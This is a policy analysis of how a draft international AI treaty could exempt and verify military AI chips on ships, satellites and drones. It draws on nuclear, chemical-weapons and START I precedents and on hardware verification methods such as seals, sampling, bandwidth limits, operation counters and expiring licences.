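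The state could not stop anyone from measuring its satellite's solar panels. If they covered 700 square metres, it would have to explain why a reconnaissance satellite needed more power than the original panels of the International Space Station produced. But it could easily justify 40 square metres, since imaging radars and communications equipment also use many kilowatts. Observation from the ground could therefore expose a data centre disguised as a reconnaissance satellite, but not a cluster just above the exemption threshold.

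This suggests a rule that is not in the draft. A classified satellite could go uninspected if its solar panels were too small to power 16 H100-equivalents. Before launching one with larger panels, the state would have to let inspectors check how much electricity its computers could draw, with the sensors covered. The permitted panel area would have to shrink as chips became more efficient. A hundred satellites just under the limit could still have as much computing capacity as the hundred ships considered earlier, with much faster links between them.

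Negotiators could instead ban covered clusters from orbit. Armed forces would currently lose very little. The Starcloud, Three-Body and Suncatcher satellites described above have around 10 H100-equivalents in total, less than the draft would allow on a single ship, and small image processors would remain legal. A ban would be much harder to agree on once SpaceX had thousands of AI satellites in orbit and paying customers for them. SpaceX would then have to either switch the satellites off, which inspectors could not visit to confirm, or steer them into the atmosphere, where radars could track their descent.

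## How earlier treaties treated small quantities and moving weapons

Nuclear and chemical agreements already contain rules for small exempt quantities and for mobile weapons. Nuclear safeguards exempt small amounts of uranium and plutonium and let a state withdraw submarine fuel from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, permitted missiles that travel by road. These agreements do not cover AI chips, so the comparisons that follow are inferences from their wording.

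### One kilogram of nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that their peaceful nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements. It calls for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. For plutonium, the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

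Paragraph 37 obliges the agency to exempt small amounts if a state asks, as long as the exempt plutonium and enriched uranium in the whole state total no more than one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium's weight is adjusted for its enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. The weight is multiplied by that share at 20 percent enrichment or more, and by five times the square of the share below 20 percent. A state could have 1.1 kilograms of uranium exempted at 90 percent enrichment, 5 kilograms at 20 percent or 80 kilograms at 5 percent. The limit is higher for weakly enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it could go into a bomb. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium have separate allowances of 10 to 20 tonnes.

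The limit applies to the state's total so that a state cannot exempt more material by opening more laboratories. If each laboratory could keep one exempt kilogram of plutonium, a state with eight laboratories could lawfully hold eight kilograms, enough for a bomb, and no single laboratory would look suspicious. The MIRI draft would allow the same kind of accumulation with chips, because its exemption applies to each set of chips separately.

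Under INFCIRC/153, the agency keeps an inventory of all the material under safeguards, and a state has to request each exemption, so the agency knows what has left the inventory. The MIRI draft exempts small sets without a request or a report. If it adopted the nuclear rule's national total without also requiring these records and requests, inspectors would have no count to compare with the limit.

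Under paragraph 38, a state that wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material must provide for bringing the exempt material back under safeguards. A similar rule for chips would apply if a navy stored exempt servers in the same depot as declared ones.

The agency also exempts some items by type. Paragraph 36 covers gram quantities of nuclear material in the sensing parts of instruments, and the model agreement sets no national total for these. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* is stricter. It lets the government request the same exemption but holds the material to the quantity limits in the American safeguards agreement. The equivalent for AI would be a performance limit per chip.

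The comparison fails over time. A kilogram of plutonium that a state exempts is still one eighth of a significant quantity ten years later. But any number of AI chips, however small, is enough for a forbidden run if the owner can wait, and better algorithms would shorten the wait every year.

AI chips are also traded far more widely than plutonium. Few organisations have any reason to own plutonium, so the agency can handle exemptions one request at a time. Companies sell AI chips by the million, and an army might buy thousands of modules in one order. Handling requests individually would be possible for servers on warships but impractical for drones.

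### One tonne of chemical agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets members keep small amounts of the agents for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets the strictest rules, which cover the chemicals on Schedule 1, including sarin, VX and mustard gas.

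Each member may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether by making them, importing them or taking them from old weapons. The annual limit matters because tests use the chemicals up. Without it, a state could use and replace a tonne every month, keeping a large production line running.

Below the national limits, the annex sets rules for each site:

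| Site | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | National limit of one tonne; reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in all, not counting those of 5 litres or less | Yes |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
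| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The last row has the same gap as a site limit on plutonium, because the annex does not limit the number of laboratories. A hundred laboratories could together make almost 10 kilograms a year without declaring any of it. Legally, the national limit of one tonne closes the gap, since it includes what these laboratories make. But inspectors do not visit them, so in practice the inspectors rely on the state's own figures.

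Inspectors concentrate on the single small-scale facility instead. The limit on vessels helps them because they can measure a vessel, and 500 litres of equipment that cannot run continuously can produce only a limited amount. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise accept some uncertainty about very small units if they had firm control over the large ones. A server's capacity is harder to judge by eye than a vessel's, because two identical-looking boxes can hold chips of very different speed.

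The chemical treaty's one-tonne limit is small compared with a military arsenal (Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes), but one tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people. The nuclear exemption is stricter, since one kilogram is too little for a bomb. The better precedent for chips depends on what negotiators fear. If they want to stop a rival from gaining a large military advantage, they could tolerate a few thousand exempt H100-equivalents, as the chemical treaty tolerates a tonne. If they believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that a single forbidden model could be catastrophic, they need an exemption too small to produce even one, and a few thousand H100-equivalents are far too many.

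An annual limit on replacements would also restrict how many chips a state could hide by falsely reporting them lost in combat, but an army in a long war might need more drones than the limit allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of sarin in battle, so its limits don't have to allow for wartime use.

The annex's first paragraph forbids members to keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of member states. If negotiators copied this rule for chips, it would bar even an exempt server from a warship on the high seas. The convention's drafters could accept the rule because gas masks can be tested on land, but a ship's AI chips are of little use to it ashore.

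The second is the notice period for transfers. Members must report any transfer between them 30 days ahead, and this originally applied to any amount. They later added an exception for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that doctors need for diagnosis, which can now be reported on the day. The MIRI draft's 14 days' notice for moving chips would probably need a similar exception, which would be easier to write into the text at the start.

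### Fuel for nuclear submarines

The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from building them, but it lets these states use nuclear material for some other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state take material out of safeguards while using it for a permitted military activity.

The state first informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised elsewhere to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives with it while safeguards are off. The two then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

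The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. Under the paragraph, it cannot involve approval of the military activity itself or access to classified knowledge about it. These limits protect a navy's secrets very well, but they are also the source of the worry.

While the fuel is at sea, the IAEA relies on the state's declaration of the quantity and its promise not to use the fuel in nuclear weapons. Paragraph 14 sets no upper limit, so an agreement that caps ordinary exemptions at one kilogram allows a state to withdraw tonnes for its submarines. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, warns that three planned programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade at 93 percent or more. A tonne at 93 percent contains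 930 kilograms of uranium-235, which would amount to about 37 significant quantities, since the IAEA sets one at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Nobody has tested the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) reviews a Canadian submarine programme as part of past practice, but Canada cancelled its plans in 1989. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, no country had concluded such an arrangement by November 2026. Australia, Brazil and South Korea were in talks.

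#### Australia

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, reports that talks on the arrangement continued in Australia in March. The talks also covered how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will account for material at the new facilities on land. IAEA staff have visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

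The three partners promise that the agency will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. They also reject the charge that they are using a loophole. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) argues that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers of material at any enrichment for purposes other than weapons. This argument answers whether Australia may have the submarines, but not Rauf's concern about what inspectors can establish while the fuel is on board. The partners' promise about verification will be hard to judge until the arrangement exists.

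#### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil is developing its own submarine and follows a parallel rule, Article 13 of its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. The article provides for "special procedures". The IAEA (2024) reports that Brazil announced in December 2021 that it would start talks on these procedures. Brazil later submitted a first proposal, according to a Brazilian working paper for an NPT conference, published by the United Nations. The talks were still going on nearly five years after the announcement.

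South Korea began much later. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that the country formally requested talks with the IAEA in September 2026 and that its first submarine is due in the mid-2030s. South Korea plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent and make the fuel at home. A foreign ministry official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks went badly. As the supplier, the United States therefore has leverage that paragraph 14 does not give the IAEA. It would have similar leverage over navies that depend on American AI chips, but less over China.

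The members also dispute who should decide. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador told the IAEA's Board of Governors in November 2026 that the Board and all member states should settle the rules for South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Australia and its partners accept that the finished arrangement goes to the Board for "appropriate action", but that phrase doesn't specify whether the Board could refuse it. Rauf wrote for InDepthNews in 2025 that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later state, so both sides have reason to contest them.

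#### A similar clause for warships

Paragraph 14 is the rule in these treaties that most closely fits the case of a destroyer's servers. The state declares a quantity of material, takes it where inspectors cannot follow, keeps the military purpose secret and returns the material to inspection afterwards. Governments have thus been willing to put a military exemption with reporting duties in writing.

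The most important difference is that inspectors checking a returning ship would have a better chance of detecting misused submarine fuel than misused chips. To make a bomb from the fuel, a state has to take it out of the reactor and process it, which would leave the declared material missing or altered. Inspectors who could measure the returning fuel might notice. Chips used for forbidden training come back intact, with the right serial numbers, and the trained model may already be on a computer elsewhere. Recounting the chips would show that none had been stolen, but not what they had been used to compute.

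Uranium fueling a submarine's reactor also cannot be in a warhead at the same time, whereas a server can search radar images by day and train a model at night. An operator ashore can use a ship's chips without physical access by sending them work over a satellite link. A state's statement that its chips are "in military use" therefore rules out few other uses.

The precedent also has a political weakness. The duties in INFCIRC/153 apply to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China run nuclear submarines without any such arrangement, but under the MIRI draft they would be the leading parties and would have to accept the duties themselves. Negotiators should probably also settle an exemption for ships before an AI agreement takes effect, because the draft allows 120 days to gather covered chips and Brazil's talks have already lasted more than ten times as long.

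### Missiles that travelled by road

Missile silos don't move, so satellites can count them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a missile weighing about 45 tonnes on a seven-axle lorry, so that an American first strike could not destroy its whole force. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, had to let these launchers move, because their survival depended on it, while still allowing the United States to verify their number.

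#### Declared areas

Article VI normally confined each road-mobile launcher to a restricted area of at most 5 square kilometres, which could hold no more than ten launchers. The garages in an area could not have room for more launchers than the treaty data listed for that area. Each base was surrounded by a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, about the size of Greece, where the launchers could move and disperse.

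The small areas made counting manageable. The Soviet Union had 288 SS-25s in 1990. At ten launchers per area, they would fit into 29 restricted areas totalling at most 145 square kilometres, in a country of 22 million square kilometres. An extra launcher anywhere else without a permitted reason would itself be a violation, so the United States could prove cheating without finding every hidden launcher. The large areas kept the launchers protected because an enemy could not cover 125,000 square kilometres with warheads.

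Ships fit this scheme fairly well. A home port could serve as the restricted area, and a navy would reveal little by declaring what its ships carry while docked there. Containers and vehicles could have home bases too. But a restricted area was useful because a launcher outside it was visible and hard to explain. A server fits in a van, and thousands of civilian owners lawfully have the same model, so someone who found one outside its declared port would need to read its serial number to know whether it belonged there.

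START I had simpler rules for missile submarines than for road-mobile missiles. It limited the submarines' missiles and listed the submarines by base, and inspectors visited the ports. Neither side had to report a submarine's position at sea. These rules are a better precedent for AI chips on a destroyer than the road-mobile rules, at least for counting. They worked because a submarine's launch tubes are built into the hull and cannot change during a patrol, so they would work less well for servers, which a crew can swap in an afternoon.

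#### Identifiers and factory gates

Each missile for a mobile launcher carried a unique identifier, a production number that the other side's inspectors could read and compare with the treaty's records. Otherwise, a state could keep spare missiles in a forest and rotate them through its bases, and inspectors would count the right total every time. A single unlisted number would expose this scheme. But inspectors could only check missiles they were shown or found, so they would miss a spare that never came near a declared base.

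The two sides therefore also monitored production. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and could check every departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. These checks gave the records a reliable starting point. START I also limited each side's stock of spare missiles for mobile launchers to 250, so that neither could reload its launchers from an unlimited reserve.

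Identifiers are the START I measure that carries over to chips most easily, because manufacturers already give their products serial numbers. Advanced chips also come from only a few plants. But each Votkinsk missile had one customer, the Russian armed forces, and went to a listed base, whereas a batch of chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before an army buys some of it. Inspectors at the factory gate would know how many chips were made there, but each resale would make the chips harder to trace. The inspectors would have no record of chips that left the factory before the agreement.

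#### Notice of dispersals

Launchers could leave their restricted areas for routine movements, relocation to another area and dispersals, in which many of them spread out at once. Article XIII allowed at most two exercise dispersals in any two calendar years, each lasting up to 30 days. Each side had to notify the other, and afterwards inspectors could visit a base to check that its launchers, including those still away, did not exceed the number listed for it.

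Article XIV covered real crises. A state that feared for the survival of its forces could begin an operational dispersal of any length. It had to notify the other side, but could then suspend inspections, displays and most other notifications until the dispersal ended. Commanders would have rejected a treaty that kept their missiles in garages during a crisis. The notice let the other side distinguish a declared dispersal from secret preparation for an attack, though it might not have been reassuring in a crisis.

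Armed forces would ask for the same freedom for ships and containers. START I limited how many missiles a state had, and dispersing them could not create more. The other side lost some information during a gap in monitoring, but could recover it by counting the launchers once they returned. An AI agreement, by contrast, limits what chips do, so a state could violate it during a single gap. The container with 64 B300 chips described earlier performs about 3.75 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, nearly four times the MIRI draft's limit on further training of an existing model. A crisis clause with no time limit would permit far more, and inspectors could not later determine what the chips had done by counting them.

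#### Display in the open

Article XII let each side ask the other to show its launchers to satellites. The country that received a request for road-mobile launchers had to open the roofs of the garages in the specified areas and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make up to seven requests a year, with no more than two for the same base. One request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers.

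For a force of 288, this meant 28 launchers at a time. Seven requests could cover at most 196, about two thirds of the force, if the requesting side used none of them for rail-mobile missiles or bombers. The choice of place and time mattered more than the total. A state with surplus launchers at a base would have had less than 12 hours to drive them away, along roads that might also be under satellite surveillance. The display required no foreign inspectors on the base and revealed nothing about the missiles' interiors.

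The comparison with chips is weakest here. An SS-25 on its lorry is recognisable in satellite images, and its appearance gives analysts most of the information they need to verify the treaty. If a navy lined up its servers on a pier, the images would show metal boxes, but not whether they held AI chips, how fast the chips were or whether they had been training a model during the voyage. A display could help analysts count container clusters, which are large enough to see, but a container full of B300s looks the same from above as one full of spare parts.

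### What happened to the rules on mobile missiles

The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia limited warheads but contained no verification rules of its own, and relied on START I remaining in force. New START, signed in 2010, replaced START I with a lighter system:

| Measure | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Where mobile launchers are based | Restricted areas of up to 5 square kilometres, inside a deployment area | At declared missile bases, without those limits on area |
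| Unique identifiers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers |
| Production | Resident inspectors at the factory gate | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves the plant |
| Display in the open on request | Seven a year | None |

The negotiators dropped the most intrusive measures and extended the least intrusive one, identifiers, which work on any type of missile without resident inspectors or limits on movement. By 2010 the two sides also had fifteen years of data about each other's forces from START I, so a lighter system gave them more confidence than it would have given countries without that data. The parties to an AI agreement would start without such a record.

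The old limits on areas and dispersals also fell on Russia alone, because the United States had cancelled its own planned mobile long-range missiles. Russia wanted to be rid of the limits. Rules on shipboard chips would bind both the United States and China, since both have large navies. But if a rule mainly restricted one side, for example because only that side put large clusters on its ships, it might be dropped as the old limits were.

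Inspections under the lighter system stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty's term ended on 5 February 2026. Without inspections, the United States could still watch Russian missile bases by satellite. Satellites would not be a comparable substitute if inspections of military AI chips stopped, because they cannot detect most of the chips or any of the training.

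## How chips that move could be checked

If a treaty exempts some deployed compute, inspectors will want to establish that a state has only as many exempt units as it declared, that nobody has joined them into a larger cluster, and that nobody has used them for forbidden training. Counting the units is the easiest of these checks, because arms inspectors have decades of practice at it. The other two checks depend largely on hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

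Military use makes these checks harder. A ship may have no network link for weeks, and an enemy may capture a chip and take it apart.

### Tags, seals and visits to port

Inspectors would get their initial chip count from factory records. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the plants that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-centre chips, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. Jetson modules contain no high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would have to count them at assembly.

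Each unit then needs an identity that is hard to copy. A secret key stored inside the chip is safer than a serial number on a label, which anyone can reprint. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only that key can produce. The check works over a short cable on a pier, without a network. It fails if engineers extract the key, because a cheap device could then produce the same signatures while the real chip was somewhere else.

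Inspectors could also attach tags and seals. A tag might be a drop of clear resin full of glitter, whose random pattern nobody can reproduce. Inspectors photograph the tag once and check it against the photo at each later visit. A seal breaks if someone opens the case. These methods are mature, and the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

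Before a destroyer leaves port, inspectors could seal the lids of its servers and the unused network sockets. If the seals are intact when the ship returns, the crew has probably not swapped the chips or added faster links, but it could have run any software. AI chips fail often enough that a crew may need to open a server at sea. To avoid this, the ship could carry sealed spare servers, so that the crew could replace a whole machine and bring the faulty one home unopened. The spares would count towards the ship's limit.

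*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends making AI chips "tamper-evident", so that any attempt to interfere with them leaves permanent traces. According to the report, this could be secure enough wherever inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Ships, aircraft and container clusters meet that condition because they return to a port, airfield or depot. An attack drone flies only once, so inspectors could only count it when the army issued it.

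Capturing a tagged server does little to undermine these methods, because it gives an enemy no power over the rest of the fleet. Depot inspections, however, reveal how many working units and spares the armed forces have, which a rival would like to know before a war.

### How many units to inspect

Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every unit. Suppose an army declares 10,000 vehicle computers but has moved 100 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those units. The chance that the army can produce the first one is 9,900 in 10,000. If it does, the chance for the second is 9,899 in 9,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the army can produce every unit picked. That chance drops just below 5 percent after 294 picks, so a sample of 294 gives inspectors 95 percent confidence of finding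 at least one missing unit.

| Missing units out of 10,000 | Sample needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 62 | 471 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The sample needed to find a gap hardly depends on the size of the fleet if the missing share is the same. When 1,000 of 100,000 units are missing, that sample is 298 units.

The amount of missing computing capacity matters more. If the vehicle computers contain Jetson T5000 modules, at least 62 would have to be missing to exceed the MIRI draft's speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors might check a sample of 471. If the units were servers with eight H100s each, 100 of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Inspectors would then want to detect a far smaller number of missing units, and would have to check a quarter of the fleet to be confident of detecting ten missing servers.

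The calculation assumes that the army cannot fetch hidden units after learning which ones the inspectors have picked. A week's notice would give it time to fetch them, but a random sample will include vehicles too far away to reach a depot in twelve hours. If inspectors only sampled the units in depots that day, the army could list the hidden ones as deployed. A rule that every unit must visit a depot once a year would eventually expose units that never came back, but not 100 modules that spent the other eleven months in a secret cluster. Those modules would need only about 45 days there to perform 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of existing models.

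A state could hide units from sample inspections by falsely reporting them lost in combat, because inspectors would draw the sample only from units still on the list. Inspectors could ask for wreckage with a readable serial number, but soldiers can rarely recover it under fire. An enemy state that captured a unit could sometimes confirm the loss by reporting its serial number.

### Keeping units apart

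Negotiators could limit the links between chips to prevent a state from connecting exempt units together. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of AI chips that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. They were looking for technical features that would make some chips safe enough to exempt from American export controls, a problem similar to exempting a ship's servers.

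*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) explains how a fixed set of chips might work. The maker assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others in that pod. A protected component called a root of trust checks these connections, and the chips stop working if it finds a change. Another design encrypts all traffic between chips, and a regulator controls how many chips can work together by limiting who gets the keys.

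*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes setting the external limit so that a pod can still receive questions and send answers, but large training runs take perhaps 100 times as long. The hundred ships considered earlier, with 16 H100s each, could perform 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days if they worked together perfectly. A hundredfold slowdown would extend this to two years, as long as a single exempt cluster would need on its own.

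On a ship, only outgoing data would need a tight limit. The chips must receive video and radar data at high speed, but they mostly send out short results. A limit of 1 megabit per second would still allow a thousand 1,000-bit sighting reports per second. It would greatly slow joint training, in which a ship has to send out its changes to the model. The 80-gigabit update in the earlier estimate would take 22 hours instead of 44 minutes.

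Low-communication training makes any such limit less reliable, since developers keep finding ways to send less data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term and warns that these may shrink quickly as distributed training improves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) noted that the right limit on external communication needed more research.

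A crude version of this is possible now. Regulators could require slow cables, and inspectors could check them and enclose the servers in tamper-resistant cases, as Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. A lock inside the chips would be harder to bypass but would require new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues think future AI chips may include the necessary encryption.

A fixed set needs no outside signal, so it works on a ship that has lost contact with the shore. An enemy who captured the set would get a small group of chips that was hard to combine with others. Repair is the weak point, because a replacement chip is not part of the original set. O'Gara and colleagues consider this a particular problem in large clusters, where chips regularly fail. A warship could carry a few spares that the maker had authorised in advance.

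Even a perfect limit on links would do nothing about a single ship that adapts an existing model by itself.

### Limiting speed and counting operations

The MIRI draft also lets the Technical Body restrict how fast chips calculate, how fast they read their memory and which number formats they use. At a tenth of their normal speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^23 FLOP. But the ship's other AI work would slow down too, including any analysis of radar images during an attack.

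Limits on number format, which Scher and colleagues propose as a way to separate AI from other computing, would suit some equipment much better. GPU cards that process radar signals by conventional methods could work with only 32-bit numbers, and the radar might perform just as well. An H100 is about 15 times slower at 32 bits than at 16, so sixteen H100s restricted this way would take about six years to reach 10^23 FLOP. The limits are less suited to separating training from inference, because both can use 8-bit numbers and developers have begun to train with 4-bit ones.

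A limit on the total number of operations would interfere less with normal use. An H100 generating text for one user has to read the whole model from memory for every token. With a 70 GB model and memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, it can generate at most 48 tokens per second. That takes 6.7 trillion operations per second, less than 1 percent of what the chip would perform in training. Sixteen H100s running this way continuously for six months would use about 1.7 × 10^21 operations.

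A destroyer could therefore leave port with an allowance of 10^22 operations, which is almost six times what six months of such work would use but only a tenth of what the ship would need to exceed the limit on adapting a model. Some ships would need a larger allowance, because serving many users at once and analysing video use the chips much more fully. A hundred ships with 10^22 operations each would together have just enough for a run of 10^24 operations if they wasted none, so the allowance would work best together with a limit on links.

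AI chips already have counters that record much of their activity. The H100's counters cover operations, memory access and traffic between chips, according to Ansari, who considers them the cheapest basis for a metering system but also the easiest to cheat. NVIDIA built them for finding faults, and software can access them. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more robust design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each checking for authorisation. Ansari describes a version in which every block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. No working prototype of this kind of metering exists, and Ansari classes it as needing research and development.

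Negotiators would have to decide what happens when the allowance runs out. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour caps that halt the chip automatically. A navy would prefer a counter that only records the excess, so that a ship's AI keeps working through a long battle and the crew can explain the overrun in port. Such a counter also works without a network and reveals little, especially if the chip reports only whether it stayed within the allowance. However, a state that had cheated would already have trained its model by the time the excess was discovered.

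Inspectors could learn more from detailed logs. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who disguises the work. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest voyages, a fleet of 300 ships would produce 15 false alarms each time it went to sea. The logs would also show inspectors when each ship had been busy.

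### Checking location by signal delay

A trusted server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its signing key.

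This check works well in port, where a server on the pier could confirm that a ship's chips were there, but poorly at sea, where satellite links add delay. Starlink adds 25 to 60 milliseconds, so a reply shows only that the chip is within about 3,750 to 9,000 kilometres. A communications satellite in high orbit adds almost half a second, which makes the check useless. Each reply is also a radio transmission that an enemy might detect, and the server could not distinguish a ship that stays silent to avoid missiles from one that is hiding something.

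A chip's location is also only indirect evidence of how it is used. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and Sanders of CNAS call location checks a partial remedy for chips that buyers pass on to forbidden users. They note that these users could still reach a chip over a network, wherever it was. Likewise, a server that stays in its declared port could train a model for someone else.

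Location checks have come closest to regular use of the remote methods. In late November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to track advanced chips with its technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those companies' chips sit in commercial data centres with permanent connections, so the requirement gives little evidence of how the technology would perform on a warship.

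American law does not yet require location verification for chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on whether the bill would require it. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* ("Chip Security Act Passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee", 2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a release from the House select committee on China that describes location verification as one of the bill's requirements. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that in December Congress was still considering whether to require trackers on some chips.

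### Licences that expire and remote shutdown

A chip could also stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie describes a simple version, "offline licensing", that a manufacturer could add to some existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the chip verifies the signature before it will run. A technician could load the licence from a memory stick.

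On a ship, a licence that lasted for a whole six-month deployment would leave time for a violation, because 16 H100s need only 73 days to adapt a model beyond the limit. A 30-day licence would interrupt that work, and the ship could receive each renewal by radio without transmitting. However, the regulator would have no new evidence for refusing a renewal unless the ship broke radio silence to send some. A licence is therefore more useful for punishing a violation that inspectors have already found than for detecting one.

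With remote shutdown, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop. A compliant crew that loses its link keeps its AI, but a crew that wants to cheat can avoid the order by switching off the ship's receiver. Cutting the link doesn't help a cheating crew if the chip has an expiring licence, because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. But jamming may then cause a compliant crew to lose its AI in the middle of a battle.

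Armed forces have their own reason to want expiring licences, because the chip in a captured drone will stop working when its licence runs out. A good laboratory would probably defeat this protection eventually. Aarne, Fist and Withers warn that commercial versions of these technologies usually cannot withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. If the attacker learned how to forge a licence, the damage could extend to the whole fleet.

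### Who would control the switch

No navy is likely to accept chips that a rival can shut down. The remote shutdown in the MIRI draft would at least need the consensus of the Executive Council. With expiring licences, a rival whose signature the chips needed could act alone. It could threaten to withhold the signature during a crisis, and if it did so, a ship using the chips would lose part of its defences when it needed them most. Commanders would also have to plan every operation around the chance of their equipment failing on a date someone else had chosen.

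*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could require cryptographic consent from several parties. With only two rivals, no rule for consent works well. If the United States and China must both sign, each can disable the chips on the other's ships by refusing. If one signature is enough, each can approve its own chips, so neither is constrained. They could give a third key to a neutral country and accept any two of the three signatures, but each would then depend on that country not siding with the other.

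A purely national system, in which each state licenses its own chips, would avoid the veto and protect against theft, capture and misuse by officers. It would be almost worthless as a treaty check, because the government that might cheat would also issue the licences. It would be somewhat more useful if each chip kept a sealed record of its licences that foreign inspectors could read in port.

In a purely local system, the maker or the inspectors set a limit before departure, such as a slow external link or an allowance of operations, and the chip enforces or records it without outside contact. Aarne and Petrie propose suitable hardware in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025). Their design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip to produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done and what it will do. A navy could accept a local system much more easily than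 a remote switch, since no rival could interfere during a voyage. The drawback is that nobody could tighten the limit at sea if better algorithms made it too generous, or stop the chips if the state broke out of the agreement.

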